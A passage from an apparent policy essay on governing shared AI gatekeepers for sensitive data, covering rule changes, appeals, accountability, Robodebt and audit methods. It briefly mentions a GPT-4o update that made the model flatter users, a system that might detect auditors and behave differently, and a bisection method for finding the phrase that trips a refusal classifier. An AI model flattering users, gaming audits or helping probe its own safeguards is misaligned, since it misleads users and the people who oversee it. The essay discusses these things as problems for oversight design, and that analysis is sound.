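Some members were also dissatisfied with the process. Michael Osterholm, who was outvoted in opposing publication of Fouchier's paper, complained to the NIH that the agenda and the choice of speakers had favoured publication. Outsiders couldn't easily judge his complaint because part of the meeting was secret. The board also had only general guidance on dual-use research to apply. On the day the March meeting began, the US government issued its first policy for regularly reviewing such research in federally funded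 laboratories.

### Who may propose a change, and on what evidence

ICANN's planned committee had a sensible rule that a topic needed the support of only two groups to go on the agenda. A gatekeeper for AI models could use a similar rule and include requesters, holders and groups that represent possible victims of misuse. In the bird flu case, a scientist who needed the missing details could lobby the government but had no formal way to make the board reconsider.

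Approving a rule change should be harder than proposing one, but giving one group a veto needs a specific justification. The registrars and registries had one because they could face penalties for a wrongful release. That would justify a veto over changes that increased their legal risk, but not over a requirement to give clearer reasons for refusals.

A rule-setter should also decide in advance what evidence will lead to a review. Under the ICANN plan, the gateway would have recommended a decision on each request and recorded how often registrars decided differently, which would have been a useful measure. If registrars rejected the gateway's recommendations in, say, 20% of trademark cases, either the recommendations or the registrars' decisions would need attention. A gatekeeper that uses AI could likewise compare its decisions with those of human reviewers.

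A scientist who gives up after a refusal leaves no sign of the research that didn't happen. Because some problems with a rule will go unnoticed in this way, every rule should have a fixed review date, even if nobody has complained.

### Emergency changes that expire

An operator may have to block a new danger before anyone can review the change, so the procedure needs an exception for emergencies. The ICANN board's emergency powers are a good starting point. The board needs a large majority to adopt an emergency rule and must vote often to keep it, and the rule can last no more than one year. A rule-setter could let the operator act alone at first, then require a vote on the change within 30 days and another every 90 days.

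An expiry date has to apply to a rule's content as well as its title. ICANN's emergency rule ended on time, but its requirements continued under another name. Similarly, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in some H5N1 experiments in 2012, and the pause lasted about a year. Both extensions may have been wise, but they show that people who are still arguing when a deadline arrives tend to keep whatever is already in place. If a rule-setter replaces a rule with one that has the same effect, the original time limit should continue to run.

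The rule-setter also has to decide what happens if it misses a vote on renewing an emergency rule. If the rule restricts ordinary information, the gatekeeper can let it lapse and return to the old rule. If it restricts information that could help someone start a pandemic, letting it lapse would cause a release that nobody could reverse, so another body, such as a court or a regulator, could take over the decision. Emergency permissions can be left to lapse, because that is the safe course.

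### The public record

ICANN publishes drafts, votes, letters, mailing lists and recordings of most meetings, so anyone can see which groups opposed automation in 2020 and why they said they did. This detail also helps readers correct ICANN's mistakes. For example, the summary of the 2020 plan lists one recommendation under two levels of agreement and omits another, but a table at the back shows what the chair decided.

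A biosecurity body can't publish everything, but it can publish the date of each rule change, the old and new wording, the votes and the general reasons, and state that some evidence is secret. A reviewer with permission to see that evidence could later check whether it supported the decision. The record of these changes should also include anything that alters access decisions without altering the wording, such as a new classifier threshold.

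### Testing a change before it takes effect

Neither ICANN nor the biosecurity board had a set of test requests to show the effect of a rule change. ICANN's pilot came closest, but it began more than three years after the team finished its plan. When a computer system applies the rules, a rule-setter can run the same requests under the old and new rules in an afternoon and publish the differences.

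A small set of tests will miss small changes. Suppose a change alters 2% of all decisions, and the rule-setter checks 50 requests chosen at random. The chance that none of the 50 decisions changes is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

So there is more than a one in three chance of missing the change, although it would affect 20,000 of every million requests. With 500 requests, the chance falls to about 0.004%. The hospital committee's 50 difficult requests are still useful because people chose them to show how the machine handles known problems, but the committee can't use them to measure how many other decisions have changed.

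A random sample of requests would also include very few from specialists, so the rule-setter should test each sensitive field separately. It should publish some of the test requests so that people can argue about the right answers, and keep the rest secret so that developers can't train a system to pass the test without improving its other decisions. It should regularly replace old requests with new ones, especially after an emergency that nobody had thought to test for.

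### When the model changes but the rule doesn't

Everything so far assumes that somebody knows a change is happening. ICANN has to vote on new wording to change a policy, but an AI gatekeeper can start making different decisions under the same wording, as the hospital's might after the hospital retrained its classifier or replaced its model.

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou put 100 sensitive questions to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4 became stricter, directly answering 21% of the questions in March and 5% in June, while GPT-3.5 became more lenient, rising from 2% to 8%. Users would have had no way to tell whether OpenAI had intended either change. The models are long obsolete, and the study didn't establish which answers were right.

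Testing doesn't always catch problems. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, although the company's written rules already prohibited its models from flattering users. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and later explained that some of its testers had felt something was slightly wrong, but that it had no specific test for flattery and the other results looked good. A gatekeeper's test requests likewise reveal only the kinds of change that somebody thought to look for.

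ICANN's gateway might have developed a similar problem. Under the original plan, it would learn from cases in which registrars rejected its recommendations. If many registrars refused valid requests because refusing was safer for them, the gateway could have learned to recommend refusal, and the rule would have changed in practice without a vote. The GNSO committee noted that the pilot does not include this kind of learning. It wants ICANN to assess the effects on data protection and human rights before using any generative AI that learns in this way.

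Average error rates can hide changes of this kind. Suppose a gatekeeper receives 1,000 legitimate requests, and the old and new models each wrongly refuse 20 of them, an error rate of 2%. If only five of those refusals are the same, the new model refuses 15 people the old one would have accepted and accepts 15 the old one would have refused. If most of the newly refused people study the same disease, the update has in effect created a rule against their field.

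The rule-setter should therefore compare individual decisions as well as averages. Before a new model replaces the old one, it can run alongside it on real requests without affecting the answers, so that people can examine the cases where the two disagree. The rule-setter could decide in advance to treat an update as an amendment, requiring the same approval, if it changes more than 1% of decisions in any field or any decision on an agreed list of important cases. A limit of zero would be impractical, because almost every update changes something and some changes correct mistakes.

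The classifier's threshold also needs checking after an update, because the same number can amount to a different policy. If the old version scores a request 0.4 and the new version scores it 0.6, a threshold of 0.5 would grant the request under one version and refuse it under the other.

All this depends on having both models available. If the holder rents its model from an AI company, the company may withdraw the old version before the holder can compare the two or go back. The holder's contract should require the company to give advance notice of any update and to keep the old version in service until the rule-setter has approved the new one. An urgent security fix could take effect immediately, but would expire like any other emergency change.

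## What can a refused person do?

Regular reviews of a rule come too late for someone who needs an answer this week. That person needs a remedy, meaning a way to make somebody check their refusal and reverse it if it was wrong. People who ask the British government for documents have a fairly complete remedy. European law gives a partial one to people affected by automated decisions or social media moderation, but people whose questions an AI model refuses have very little recourse.

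### What a remedy consists of

Suppose the hospital's gatekeeper refuses the university group that studies obesity. The group would need five things:

- Notice that the gatekeeper refused the request. If it quietly returned less data, the researchers might conclude that the hospital had nothing better.
- Reasons specific enough to show whether the problem was the topic, the purpose or a missing document.
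- A human at the hospital who has the power to reverse the decision.
- An appeal to somebody independent of the hospital.
- A time limit at each stage, because a correct answer is useless after the research grant has ended.

The need to tell people they have been refused is easy to overlook when the holder runs an AI model. The model can give a deliberately vague answer, or the system can pass the question to a weaker model, without the user realising.

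### Freedom of information in the UK

The UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000 lets anyone ask a public authority for information. The authority normally has 20 working days to respond and must say in writing whether it holds the information. If it refuses, it must name the exemption it relies on and explain why it applies. The requester can ask for an internal review, preferably by a different official, and then complain to the Information Commissioner, an independent regulator. Either side can appeal the Commissioner's decision to a tribunal.

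Refusals are common. According to the Cabinet Office's *Freedom of Information statistics* (2026), central government bodies received 20,592 requests between January and March 2026. They were able to decide whether to release the information in 14,639 cases. They granted 37% of these in full and withheld at least some of the information in 52%. More than a quarter of those refusals were because of the cost of answering.

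Few people challenge a refusal. Requesters asked for an internal review of 13% of the 24,051 full or partial refusals in 2024 covered by the Cabinet Office's annual *Freedom of Information statistics* (2025). Officials changed the decision at least partly in 677 cases, or 27% of the reviews with a known outcome. *Asking for more* (Rosenbaum, 2026) gives a figure of 28% for 2025.

Rosenbaum, who trains people to use the Act, thinks incentives explain many of these mistakes. Some officials fear trouble if they release something they shouldn't, but get little blame if a colleague later reverses their refusal, so they refuse when in doubt. An AI company's staff could easily have the same incentive when they set a classifier's threshold.

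The weakest part of the British system is its time limits. The Act sets no deadline for an internal review or for the Commissioner's decision. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) received more than 10,000 complaints about freedom of information in the year to March 2026, up over 40% on the year before, according to its *Objective 3*. By the end of March, the ICO was taking more than nine months to assign an ordinary complaint to a member of staff, according to its *Performance and Impact Report Q4 2025/26* (2026). Three months earlier, the wait was six months.

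Even a legal deadline needs someone to enforce it. The ICO issued eight enforcement notices in 2025/26 over backlogs that affected almost 2,500 requests. It found that one hospital trust in Cambridge had 222 open requests, 67 of them more than a year old.

The United States has a similar problem. The Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026) shows that federal agencies received 32,059 appeals in fiscal year 2025, 59% more than the year before, and that the backlog of appeals more than doubled. Appeals took about 94 days on average.

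### Automated decisions in European law

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person reach a human, give their side and contest the decision.

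This right can apply even when one company calculates a score and another formally makes the decision. Otherwise, companies could easily avoid it. In a case the Court of Justice of the European Union considered in 2023, a lender refused a person a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that the person would repay a debt. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that the Court found that the scoring is itself an automated decision if the other company "draws strongly" on it to decide about a contract.

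The ruling could matter for systems such as DUOS, where an algorithm suggests a decision and a committee makes it. If the committee approved nearly every suggestion without looking at the requests, a court might rule that the algorithm had made the decisions.

A second case concerned the explanation a refused person can expect. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer's credit score was good, according to the legal blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, the company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over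 the algorithm isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it. It may be appropriate to explain how far different data would have changed the result.

For the obesity researchers, an explanation of this kind might be: "The gatekeeper refused because you described the study as obesity research. It would have granted the same request for a study of how obesity leads to diabetes."

### Would a gatekeeper's refusal count?

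Some refusals would probably fall under Article 22 of the GDPR, but most wouldn't. The GDPR protects only individuals, so a company or university couldn't invoke Article 22 on its own behalf. The decision also has to involve personal data. A gatekeeper processes personal data when it checks a scientist's identity and employer, but it may not when it looks only at the words of an anonymous question.

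A significant effect is the hardest condition to meet. Someone who can't get a chatbot to answer one question about microfluidics loses a few minutes, and a court is unlikely to treat this like the refusal of a loan. A virologist who can't use a specialised model for a three-year project has a much better case. The €10 phone contract suggests that the sum doesn't have to be large, but the Court of Justice was ruling on the explanation and didn't decide how serious an effect has to be.

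Tiered access would tend to give requesters more rights under Article 22 than a system that treats everyone alike, because it uses their personal data and can shut them out for a long time. But Article 22 applies to each decision separately, so it wouldn't help someone who lost a few minutes to each of 300 refusals.

These rights can also change. The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but loosened its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The ICO began consulting on new guidance in March 2026.

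### Asking Google to remove a search result

In 2014, the Court of Justice ruled in favour of Mario Costeja González, a Spaniard. Searches for his name brought up an old newspaper notice about the auction of his property to pay debts. The Court decided that people can ask a search engine to remove links from the results for their name if the information is inadequate, irrelevant or excessive, though the page itself can stay online. The search engine can refuse if the public has a strong enough interest in finding the information, for example because the person is a politician.

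A court made the rule, but Google applies it. A person submits a form listing the links and the reasons for removing them, and Google's staff weigh privacy against the public interest. If Google refuses, the person can complain to a national data protection authority or go to court. In 2019, Theo Bertram and colleagues, most of them at Google, reported that people had asked Google to remove 3.2 million links in five years and that Google had removed a little under half.

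The person who applies to Google wants a link removed from the results for a name, so a refusal keeps the link available. When Google agrees, people who search for the name lose access to the link, and they can't appeal because they don't know which link is missing. The publisher of the page might object on their behalf, but would first have to find out about the removal. Google used to tell publishers about removals, and in 2020 the Swedish data protection authority fined the company partly for doing so, because the notices could expose the people who had applied.

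If a shared AI gatekeeper told a requester that it was withholding a patient's psychiatric records, it would reveal that the patient had some. It could avoid this by giving the same notice in response to every request about a named patient. British authorities do something similar when they refuse to confirm or deny that they hold a document, as the Freedom of Information Act allows in some cases.

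### Appeals against social media platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act gives social media users a more complete remedy. A platform that removes a post must give reasons and let the user complain, and it can't leave the decision on the complaint entirely to a machine. The user can also take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. These bodies normally have 90 days to decide, but their decisions don't bind the platform.

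*Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) summarises European Commission figures published in February 2026. Users had contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms had reversed about 30% of them.

One of the independent bodies is Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, which handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube (*Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026*, 2026). It started with a grant from the trust that runs Meta's Oversight Board, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute settlements*. An appeal body for AI companies would be more convincing if its founding money came from a source unconnected to those companies, though the grant doesn't prove that Appeals Centre Europe is biased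 towards Meta.

Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026. It disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it could review the content. But the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reports that the centre could review the content in only about 3,000 of more than 10,000 decisions.

When a platform doesn't supply the content, the centre can decide in the user's favour by default. RTÉ reported that about two-thirds of the decisions against platforms in the centre's first report were default decisions. This rule stops a platform from defeating an appeal by ignoring it. It would suit an AI gatekeeper for electricity readings, but for pathogen data, a missed deadline should send the case to an outside reviewer instead.

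### What the reversal rates prove

| Who reviewed the decision | Cases | Changed at least partly |
|---|---|---|
| UK authorities, internal reviews, 2024 | 3,054 | 27% of known outcomes |
| UK Information Commissioner, complaints made in 2023 | 646 with known outcomes | 24% |
| UK tribunal, 2025/26 | 322 | 26% |
| Platforms' own complaint systems in the EU | 165 million | About 30% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, where it could review the content | Nearly 3,000 | 59% |

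These figures show that appeals are worth having, since each type of reviewer changed a substantial share of the decisions it examined. But they don't measure how often the original decisions were wrong. In 2024, British authorities changed 677 of their 24,051 refusals, or 2.8%. If unchallenged refusals were wrong as often as challenged ones, the share of wrong refusals would be about 27%. The true share is probably between the two, because people with a strong case are more likely to ask for a review.

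A reversal doesn't always correct a wrongful refusal either. Both sides in a British case can go to the tribunal, so some of its reversals favour the authority. At Appeals Centre Europe, users can also complain about posts that a platform left up. Euronews (2026) reports that the centre reviewed 1,400 decisions to leave up alleged hate speech and overturned 70% of them, or 980. If those were all among the 3,000 or so decisions in which it saw the content, more than half of its disagreements with platforms were over posts it thought should have come down.

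A low rate would be just as hard to interpret. It could mean that the first decisions were good, or that the reviewer tended to agree with whoever made them. A shared gatekeeper should therefore publish the number of refusals and appeals, and the results separately for refusals and releases, with a separate line for default decisions.

### What AI companies offer

When a chatbot refuses a question, the user can usually rephrase it or press a feedback button. The feedback may help the company improve its model, but nobody has to reply. The user can also ask the chatbot why it refused, but the answer may be a guess, as it may have been when Bryson asked about microfluidics.

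OpenAI and Anthropic let people appeal account suspensions, and the company that suspended the account decides the appeal. This covers the most serious refusals, since a suspended user loses all access, but a scientist can lose weeks of work to individual refusals without ever being suspended.

Trusted-access programmes spare some specialists these refusals, but an applicant the company rejects seems to have no right to detailed reasons, a deadline or an outside appeal. This gap is more serious than the lack of an appeal for single questions, because one rejection can affect every question the applicant would have asked.

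The companies can reasonably argue that they couldn't have a person examine every refusal. Suppose a chatbot receives 100 million requests a day (an invented figure) and refuses 0.05% of them, the rate Anthropic reported for its 2026 classifiers. That is 50,000 refusals a day. If users appealed against 13% of them, as in the British figures, the company would receive 6,500 appeals a day. Reviewing these at ten minutes each would take about 155 people working seven hours a day. The company would receive more appeals in two days than the ICO received freedom of information complaints in a year.

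Most chatbot users would probably not bother to appeal, so the real number could be much lower. But software can now write appeals. Rosenbaum thinks AI is probably one reason requests to British government departments rose by 21% in 2025, since chatbots suggest making a request and offer to draft it.

A company could still review the refusals that matter most. A second model could recheck any refusal at the user's request, and a person could review those that affected a verified professional's work or blocked access for a long time. There are far fewer rejected applications for trusted access than refused questions, so the company could explain each rejection in writing and have a person review it.

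### Would reasons help people get around the rules?

The main objection to giving reasons is that a malicious requester can learn from them. If the gatekeeper says it refused a question for naming a particular virus, the requester can leave out the name and try again. A numerical score would be even more useful to an attacker, who could make small changes to the question and keep the ones that lowered the score.

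Withholding the reason for a refusal doesn't always hinder attackers much. Suppose a request contains 20 phrases, and one of them causes the refusal. An attacker who doesn't know which one can remove half of them, see whether the gatekeeper still refuses, and continue with the half that contains the problem. This takes at most five attempts, because five halvings are enough to find one phrase among as many as 32. Real classifiers also respond to meaning and context, so the search would usually be harder. But honest users are much less likely to try it, so withholding the reason may hurt them more than it hurts attackers. Withholding it works better if the gatekeeper limits the number of attempts or can identify who is making them.

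One reply to the objection is that the gatekeeper could give less detailed reasons when the information is more hazardous. For electricity readings, it could quote the rule and explain what would change the answer. For advanced virology, it could name the missing credential, which doesn't help anyone reword a question. For the most dangerous subjects, it might state only that it had refused and how to appeal. The Freedom of Information Act already lets an authority withhold an explanation that would itself reveal exempt information.

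The gatekeeper could use the same wording for refusals across a whole field, so that a refusal doesn't draw attention to an idea hazard by singling out the one promising idea.

Another reply is confidential review, in which an independent person sees the full reasons even if the requester can't. Under the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, a company that wants to withhold part of an explanation as a trade secret has to give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. The judgment also bars countries from making a blanket rule that trade secrets override the right to an explanation. A gatekeeper's reviewer could see the classifier's score, the exact rule and the requester's earlier questions.

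Those earlier questions matter because someone may be collecting a dangerous answer in pieces, and a reviewer who looked at each refusal separately could release the missing piece without noticing. Rosenbaum mentions press reports that British officials fear agents of hostile states, particularly China, are using freedom of information requests to gather information this way. Journalists and campaigners reply that the law already accounts for this risk.

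When a review is confidential, the requester can't see the argument against them and so can't answer it. British courts sometimes appoint a security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, to challenge secret evidence on behalf of the person it affects. An appeal body could retain a few independent scientists for the same purpose. They could explain, for instance, that a method the classifier flags as suspicious is routine in vaccine research.

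The gatekeeper can also correct a mistake for everyone it affected, without explaining the details to any of them. If the obesity researchers win their appeal because the classifier had misread "diabetes research", the hospital should release the data to them, correct the classifier, run earlier refusals through it again, and contact the people whose answers have changed. This would help researchers who never appealed, and reviewers could save work by grouping similar appeals and deciding them together.

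Sometimes the gatekeeper applies the rule correctly but the rule itself is the problem, for example because it excludes every scientist without an institution. The appeal body may have no power to grant the refused person's request, but it could send the case to the rule-setter and require it to publish a reply.

To correct old refusals, the hospital has to keep a record of them and of how to contact the people who were refused. Some scientists fear this kind of record, so the hospital should delete it after a fixed period, such as a year, unless an appeal is still open.

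## Who answers for a wrong decision, and who checks the gatekeeper?

An appeal can reverse one refusal, but it doesn't settle who must explain the mistake, who pays for the damage, or who looks for mistakes that nobody appeals. When a clerk refuses a request, the clerk's employer usually answers for it. But at least five parties may contribute to a shared AI gatekeeper's decision, and each can blame another.

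### What accountability requires

The political scientist Mark Bovens defined accountability in 2007 as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a regulator, a parliament or a manager. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, finds the same parts in Magna Carta. The barons of England were to elect 25 of their own, any four of whom could take a complaint to the king. If he didn't fix the problem, the 25 could use force. Kun argues that there is no accountability without a sanction, and that the process should end in changes to the AI system, with punishment for past mistakes only a means to that end.

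Many checks on AI supply only some of these parts. According to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a written record of a decision makes people answerable for it, but they become accountable only if their explanation can lead to a correction or a penalty. Outside evaluators at AI companies can mostly ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything.

### Two wrong decisions

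Suppose several hospitals share a gatekeeper for genetic data. A joint committee sets the access rule, which allows non-commercial diabetes research. A contractor turns this rule into a detailed policy, an AI company supplies the model that reads the policy, and an IT firm runs the system. The holder is the hospital whose patients gave the data.

The gatekeeper might release data to a company that disclosed, deep in an appendix to its application, that it would use the results to price insurance. It might also refuse a university group that is testing whether a weight-loss drug helps people with diabetes, because the model classed the study as obesity research, and the group might then lose its grant.

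| Party | Excuse for the wrongful release | Excuse for the wrongful refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-setter (committee) | The rule banned commercial use | The rule allowed the study |
| Translator (contractor) | The committee approved the policy | The committee supplied no example like this one |
| Developer (AI company) | The contract told customers to test the model | The contract never promised perfect accuracy |
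| Operator (IT firm) | The software ran as supplied | The error rate was within the agreed limit |
| Holder (hospital) | Others ran the system | The group could have applied again |

All of these statements could be true. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to find one who deserves the blame for all of it.

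European law offers a partial answer for the release. Under the GDPR, a patient can claim full compensation from any organisation that bears some responsibility for the damage, and that organisation can then recover the others' shares from them. The patient doesn't have to work out which organisation made the mistake. The university group has no similar right, and it would struggle to put a monetary value on research it never did.

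A rule-setter could give requesters comparable protection by naming one party, probably the operator, that must answer for every wrongful refusal. The operator could recover its costs from the contractor or the AI company under its contracts with them, so it would have a reason to keep good evidence of what went wrong.

Penalizing the operator only for wrongful releases would encourage it to refuse too much. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention the surgeon who keeps a low death rate by turning away the sickest patients. They suggest that reviewers should judge how people made a decision, including whether they responded in writing to warnings, and defend reasonable decisions that turned out badly.

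### Is there a responsibility gap?

Some philosophers think paperwork can't fully solve the problem. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that we can fairly hold people responsible only for what they can foresee and control. Nobody, not even its builders, can fully predict what a machine will do after it has learned from data. The machine can't bear responsibility either, so nobody is responsible for some of its actions. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007.

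One reply is that choosing to use an unpredictable machine is itself a decision. Someone who keeps a tiger can't predict when it will bite, but many countries still make the keeper pay for the injury. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), adds that responsibility takes several forms, and people can owe an explanation or a remedy without deserving blame.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) take a middle position. They distinguish four gaps, in blame, moral accountability, public accountability and people's sense of their own duties, and think each needs a different remedy. John Danaher (2022) even sees some benefit in a gap, because it can spare people from blame for tragic choices that have no good answer.

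For an information gatekeeper, the responsibility gap looks fairly narrow. Testing can show roughly how many biologists a classifier will wrongly refuse in a year, even though nobody can predict which ones. Whoever approves a threshold that will cause about 5,000 wrongful refusals a year can reasonably be expected to justify that number. Matthias's argument is stronger for a type of error that nobody had seen or could have tested for. Even then, somebody can have a duty to compensate the victim and repair the system.

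### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme used an automated process to find people the government thought had received too much welfare. The process involved no machine learning, yet it took more than a decade to sort out who was to blame.

The law based many benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office had income figures for longer periods, often a whole year. The scheme divided the total by the number of fortnights and assumed the person had earned the average in each one. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then spent six months unemployed and on benefits, correctly reporting no income. The average over the year's 26 fortnights is A$1,000, so the scheme would treat the student as having earned that much in every fortnight on benefits. It would demand money back unless the student could prove otherwise, perhaps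 with payslips from years before.

The official summary of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme says that income averaging, as the government used it, was neither accurate nor lawful. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that the method would need a change in the law, but the cabinet approved the scheme without hearing of the warning. Robodebt was a much larger version of the problem Citron found in Colorado, where the encoded rule differed from the legal one.

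Many people complained about the scheme. By late 2016, it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. The magazine also quotes the Royal Commission on public reports of families struggling to pay and of a young man's suicide. From 2017, members of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals ruled that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. An appeal by the department would have produced a published ruling, but the department didn't appeal and kept using averaging on everyone else, so each successful challenge helped only the person who brought it.

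Outside oversight failed too. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated Robodebt in 2017, but the Royal Commission found that officials had misled the investigation about the legal advice. The Commission's report also strongly criticised the offices of the Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner, according to the legal blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). The scheme ended only when the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court in November 2019.

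By then it had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, as Mortgage Business reports. Jones, in *Fearful and forceless*, puts the number at 433,000, which makes the average debt about A$4,000. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims, perhaps because it defines them more broadly.

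The Royal Commission heard from 115 witnesses over 46 days of hearings, according to JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023). The commission called the Robodebt scheme "neither fair nor legal" and, in a sealed chapter, referred several people for possible civil or criminal action.

In Bovens's terms, Australia now had a forum that could ask questions and pass judgement, but the consequences were slow and uncertain. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate the six officials referred to it. IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals* quotes its explanation that it was unlikely to find new evidence and could not impose a sanction. The commission later reversed that decision, heard 39 witnesses in private and published a 445-page report in 2026. Independent Australia's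 *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* criticises the secrecy of the hearings. The government had meanwhile refunded the money and settled a class action, so taxpayers bore the cost.

Robodebt shows that many complaints and several oversight bodies may not be enough if nobody has both the evidence that a rule is unlawful and the power to suspend it. Because Robodebt collected debts and did not control information, we can't use it to estimate how often an information gatekeeper would fail. A shared gatekeeper could give its appeal body the power to suspend rules. For example, if three appeals against a rule succeeded for the same reason, the operator would have to stop applying the disputed part until the rule-setter had reviewed it.

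### Does a human in the loop help?

A common response to failures like Robodebt is to require that a person approve the machine's decisions, but that person needs the power to disagree. Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, describes an Australian research organisation's warning about a tool that decides how much home care older people receive. The tool often underestimates their needs, but the human assessors are not allowed to correct its results.

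People who can overrule a machine often don't. Linda Skitka and colleagues (1999) gave students a simulated flying task with reliable gauges. Some students also had an automated aid that occasionally failed. Students with the aid missed 41% of the problems it failed to report, compared with 3% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time, although the gauges showed the error.

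Experience only partly protects people from following an AI's mistakes. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to about 46%.

Other studies are more encouraging. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had produced some incorrect risk scores. The call workers didn't know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. In experiments in the Netherlands, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) found that people were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert.

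The hotline workers had talked to the caller and could look up the family's records. That may explain much of the difference between them and the radiologists, though the radiologists also had the images in front of them and still deferred. A busy reviewer may lack such information, and one who sees only the gatekeeper's summary and recommendation has little basis for disagreeing.

A gatekeeper's operator could show reviewers the full request and reveal the machine's recommendation only after they have written down their own answer. It could also mix in cases where the machine's recommendation is deliberately wrong, and measure how many the reviewers catch. If they catch only 20%, the operator shouldn't describe human review as a safeguard.

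The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person closest to an automated system a "moral crumple zone", because that person can absorb the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. A reviewer who has 50 cases a day and ten minutes for each could easily end up in this position. The manager who set that workload should answer for the results.

### Four ways to check a gatekeeper

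Anyone checking a gatekeeper's decisions has to start with the records, which are often poor even when people make the decisions. Australia's national auditor examined how three government departments had handled freedom of information requests. IDM's *Federal FOI Administration Fails Pro-Disclosure Test* reports that when departments refused requests because documents were missing, their records didn't consistently support the refusals. One department had consulted its minister's office on 82 of 197 sampled requests, and the auditor couldn't tell whether this had changed any decisions.

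A machine can record every decision automatically, but its operator could later alter an embarrassing entry. One defence is to link the entries:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here H is a function that turns any text into a short fingerprint, and hₙ₋₁ is the fingerprint of the previous entry. Changing an old entry alters every later fingerprint. If the operator publishes the latest fingerprint each day, an auditor can detect tampering, and the operator doesn't have to publish the requests themselves.

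The method can't show that an entry was true when the operator made it, or that the operator recorded every request. Requesters could help catch missing entries if each received a receipt and could check it against the log.

An auditor can pick past decisions at random and have qualified people decide them again. If 1% of the gatekeeper's releases were wrongful, a random sample of 300 releases would contain none of them only about 5% of the time. Finding no wrongful releases in such a sample is therefore fairly good evidence that the true rate is below 1%.

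That may be good enough for electricity readings but not for pathogen data, where a rate just under 1% would still mean almost 10,000 wrongful releases in a million. Auditors would need about 300,000 clean checks to show with the same confidence that the rate was below one in 100,000, so they should also check higher-risk cases, such as releases that narrowly passed the threshold.

**Undisclosed test requests.** Kun describes studies of discrimination in which the same landlord is approached by two people who are very similar but differ in, for example, ethnicity. Auditors could similarly send a gatekeeper the same request twice, once from a famous university and once from a small college, and compare the answers. This would detect unfair treatment that can't be seen in any single decision.

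Surprise inspections matter, as a scandal over breast implants showed. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026), which uses "gatekeeper" for auditors and certifiers, describes how the French manufacturer PIP filled implants with industrial silicone. The certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system without unannounced inspections. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in 2017 that the rules then in force imposed no general duty to carry out such inspections. German courts cleared the certifier, while French courts found it negligent for the same conduct. EU rules now require unannounced visits.

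An operator that recognises the auditor's account can use software to treat it better than others automatically. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, detected laboratory tests and reduced their emissions only then. Auditors should therefore use ordinary accounts and requests copied from real traffic. They also need legal permission, because the terms of service of many AI tools prohibit or discourage the work needed to find their flaws, as *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) points out.

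Testing whether the gatekeeper wrongly releases information is risky, because if it does, the tester receives hazardous information. An auditor could avoid this by adding a harmless invented substance to the restricted list and then asking about it.

An operator could publish one policy and run another. To prevent this, it could publish fingerprints of the approved policy, model and threshold, and use special hardware that signs a statement of which software it is running. An auditor could then compare the signed statement with the published fingerprints. Apple uses a version of this idea for the servers that handle some of its AI requests.

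*Accountable Algorithms* (Joshua Kroll and colleagues, 2017) goes further and proposes zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a decision followed a fixed rule without revealing the rule. They work best for simple programs and require a lot of computation for large AI models. They can prove that the approved model produced a decision, but someone still has to judge whether the model applied the term "non-commercial" correctly.

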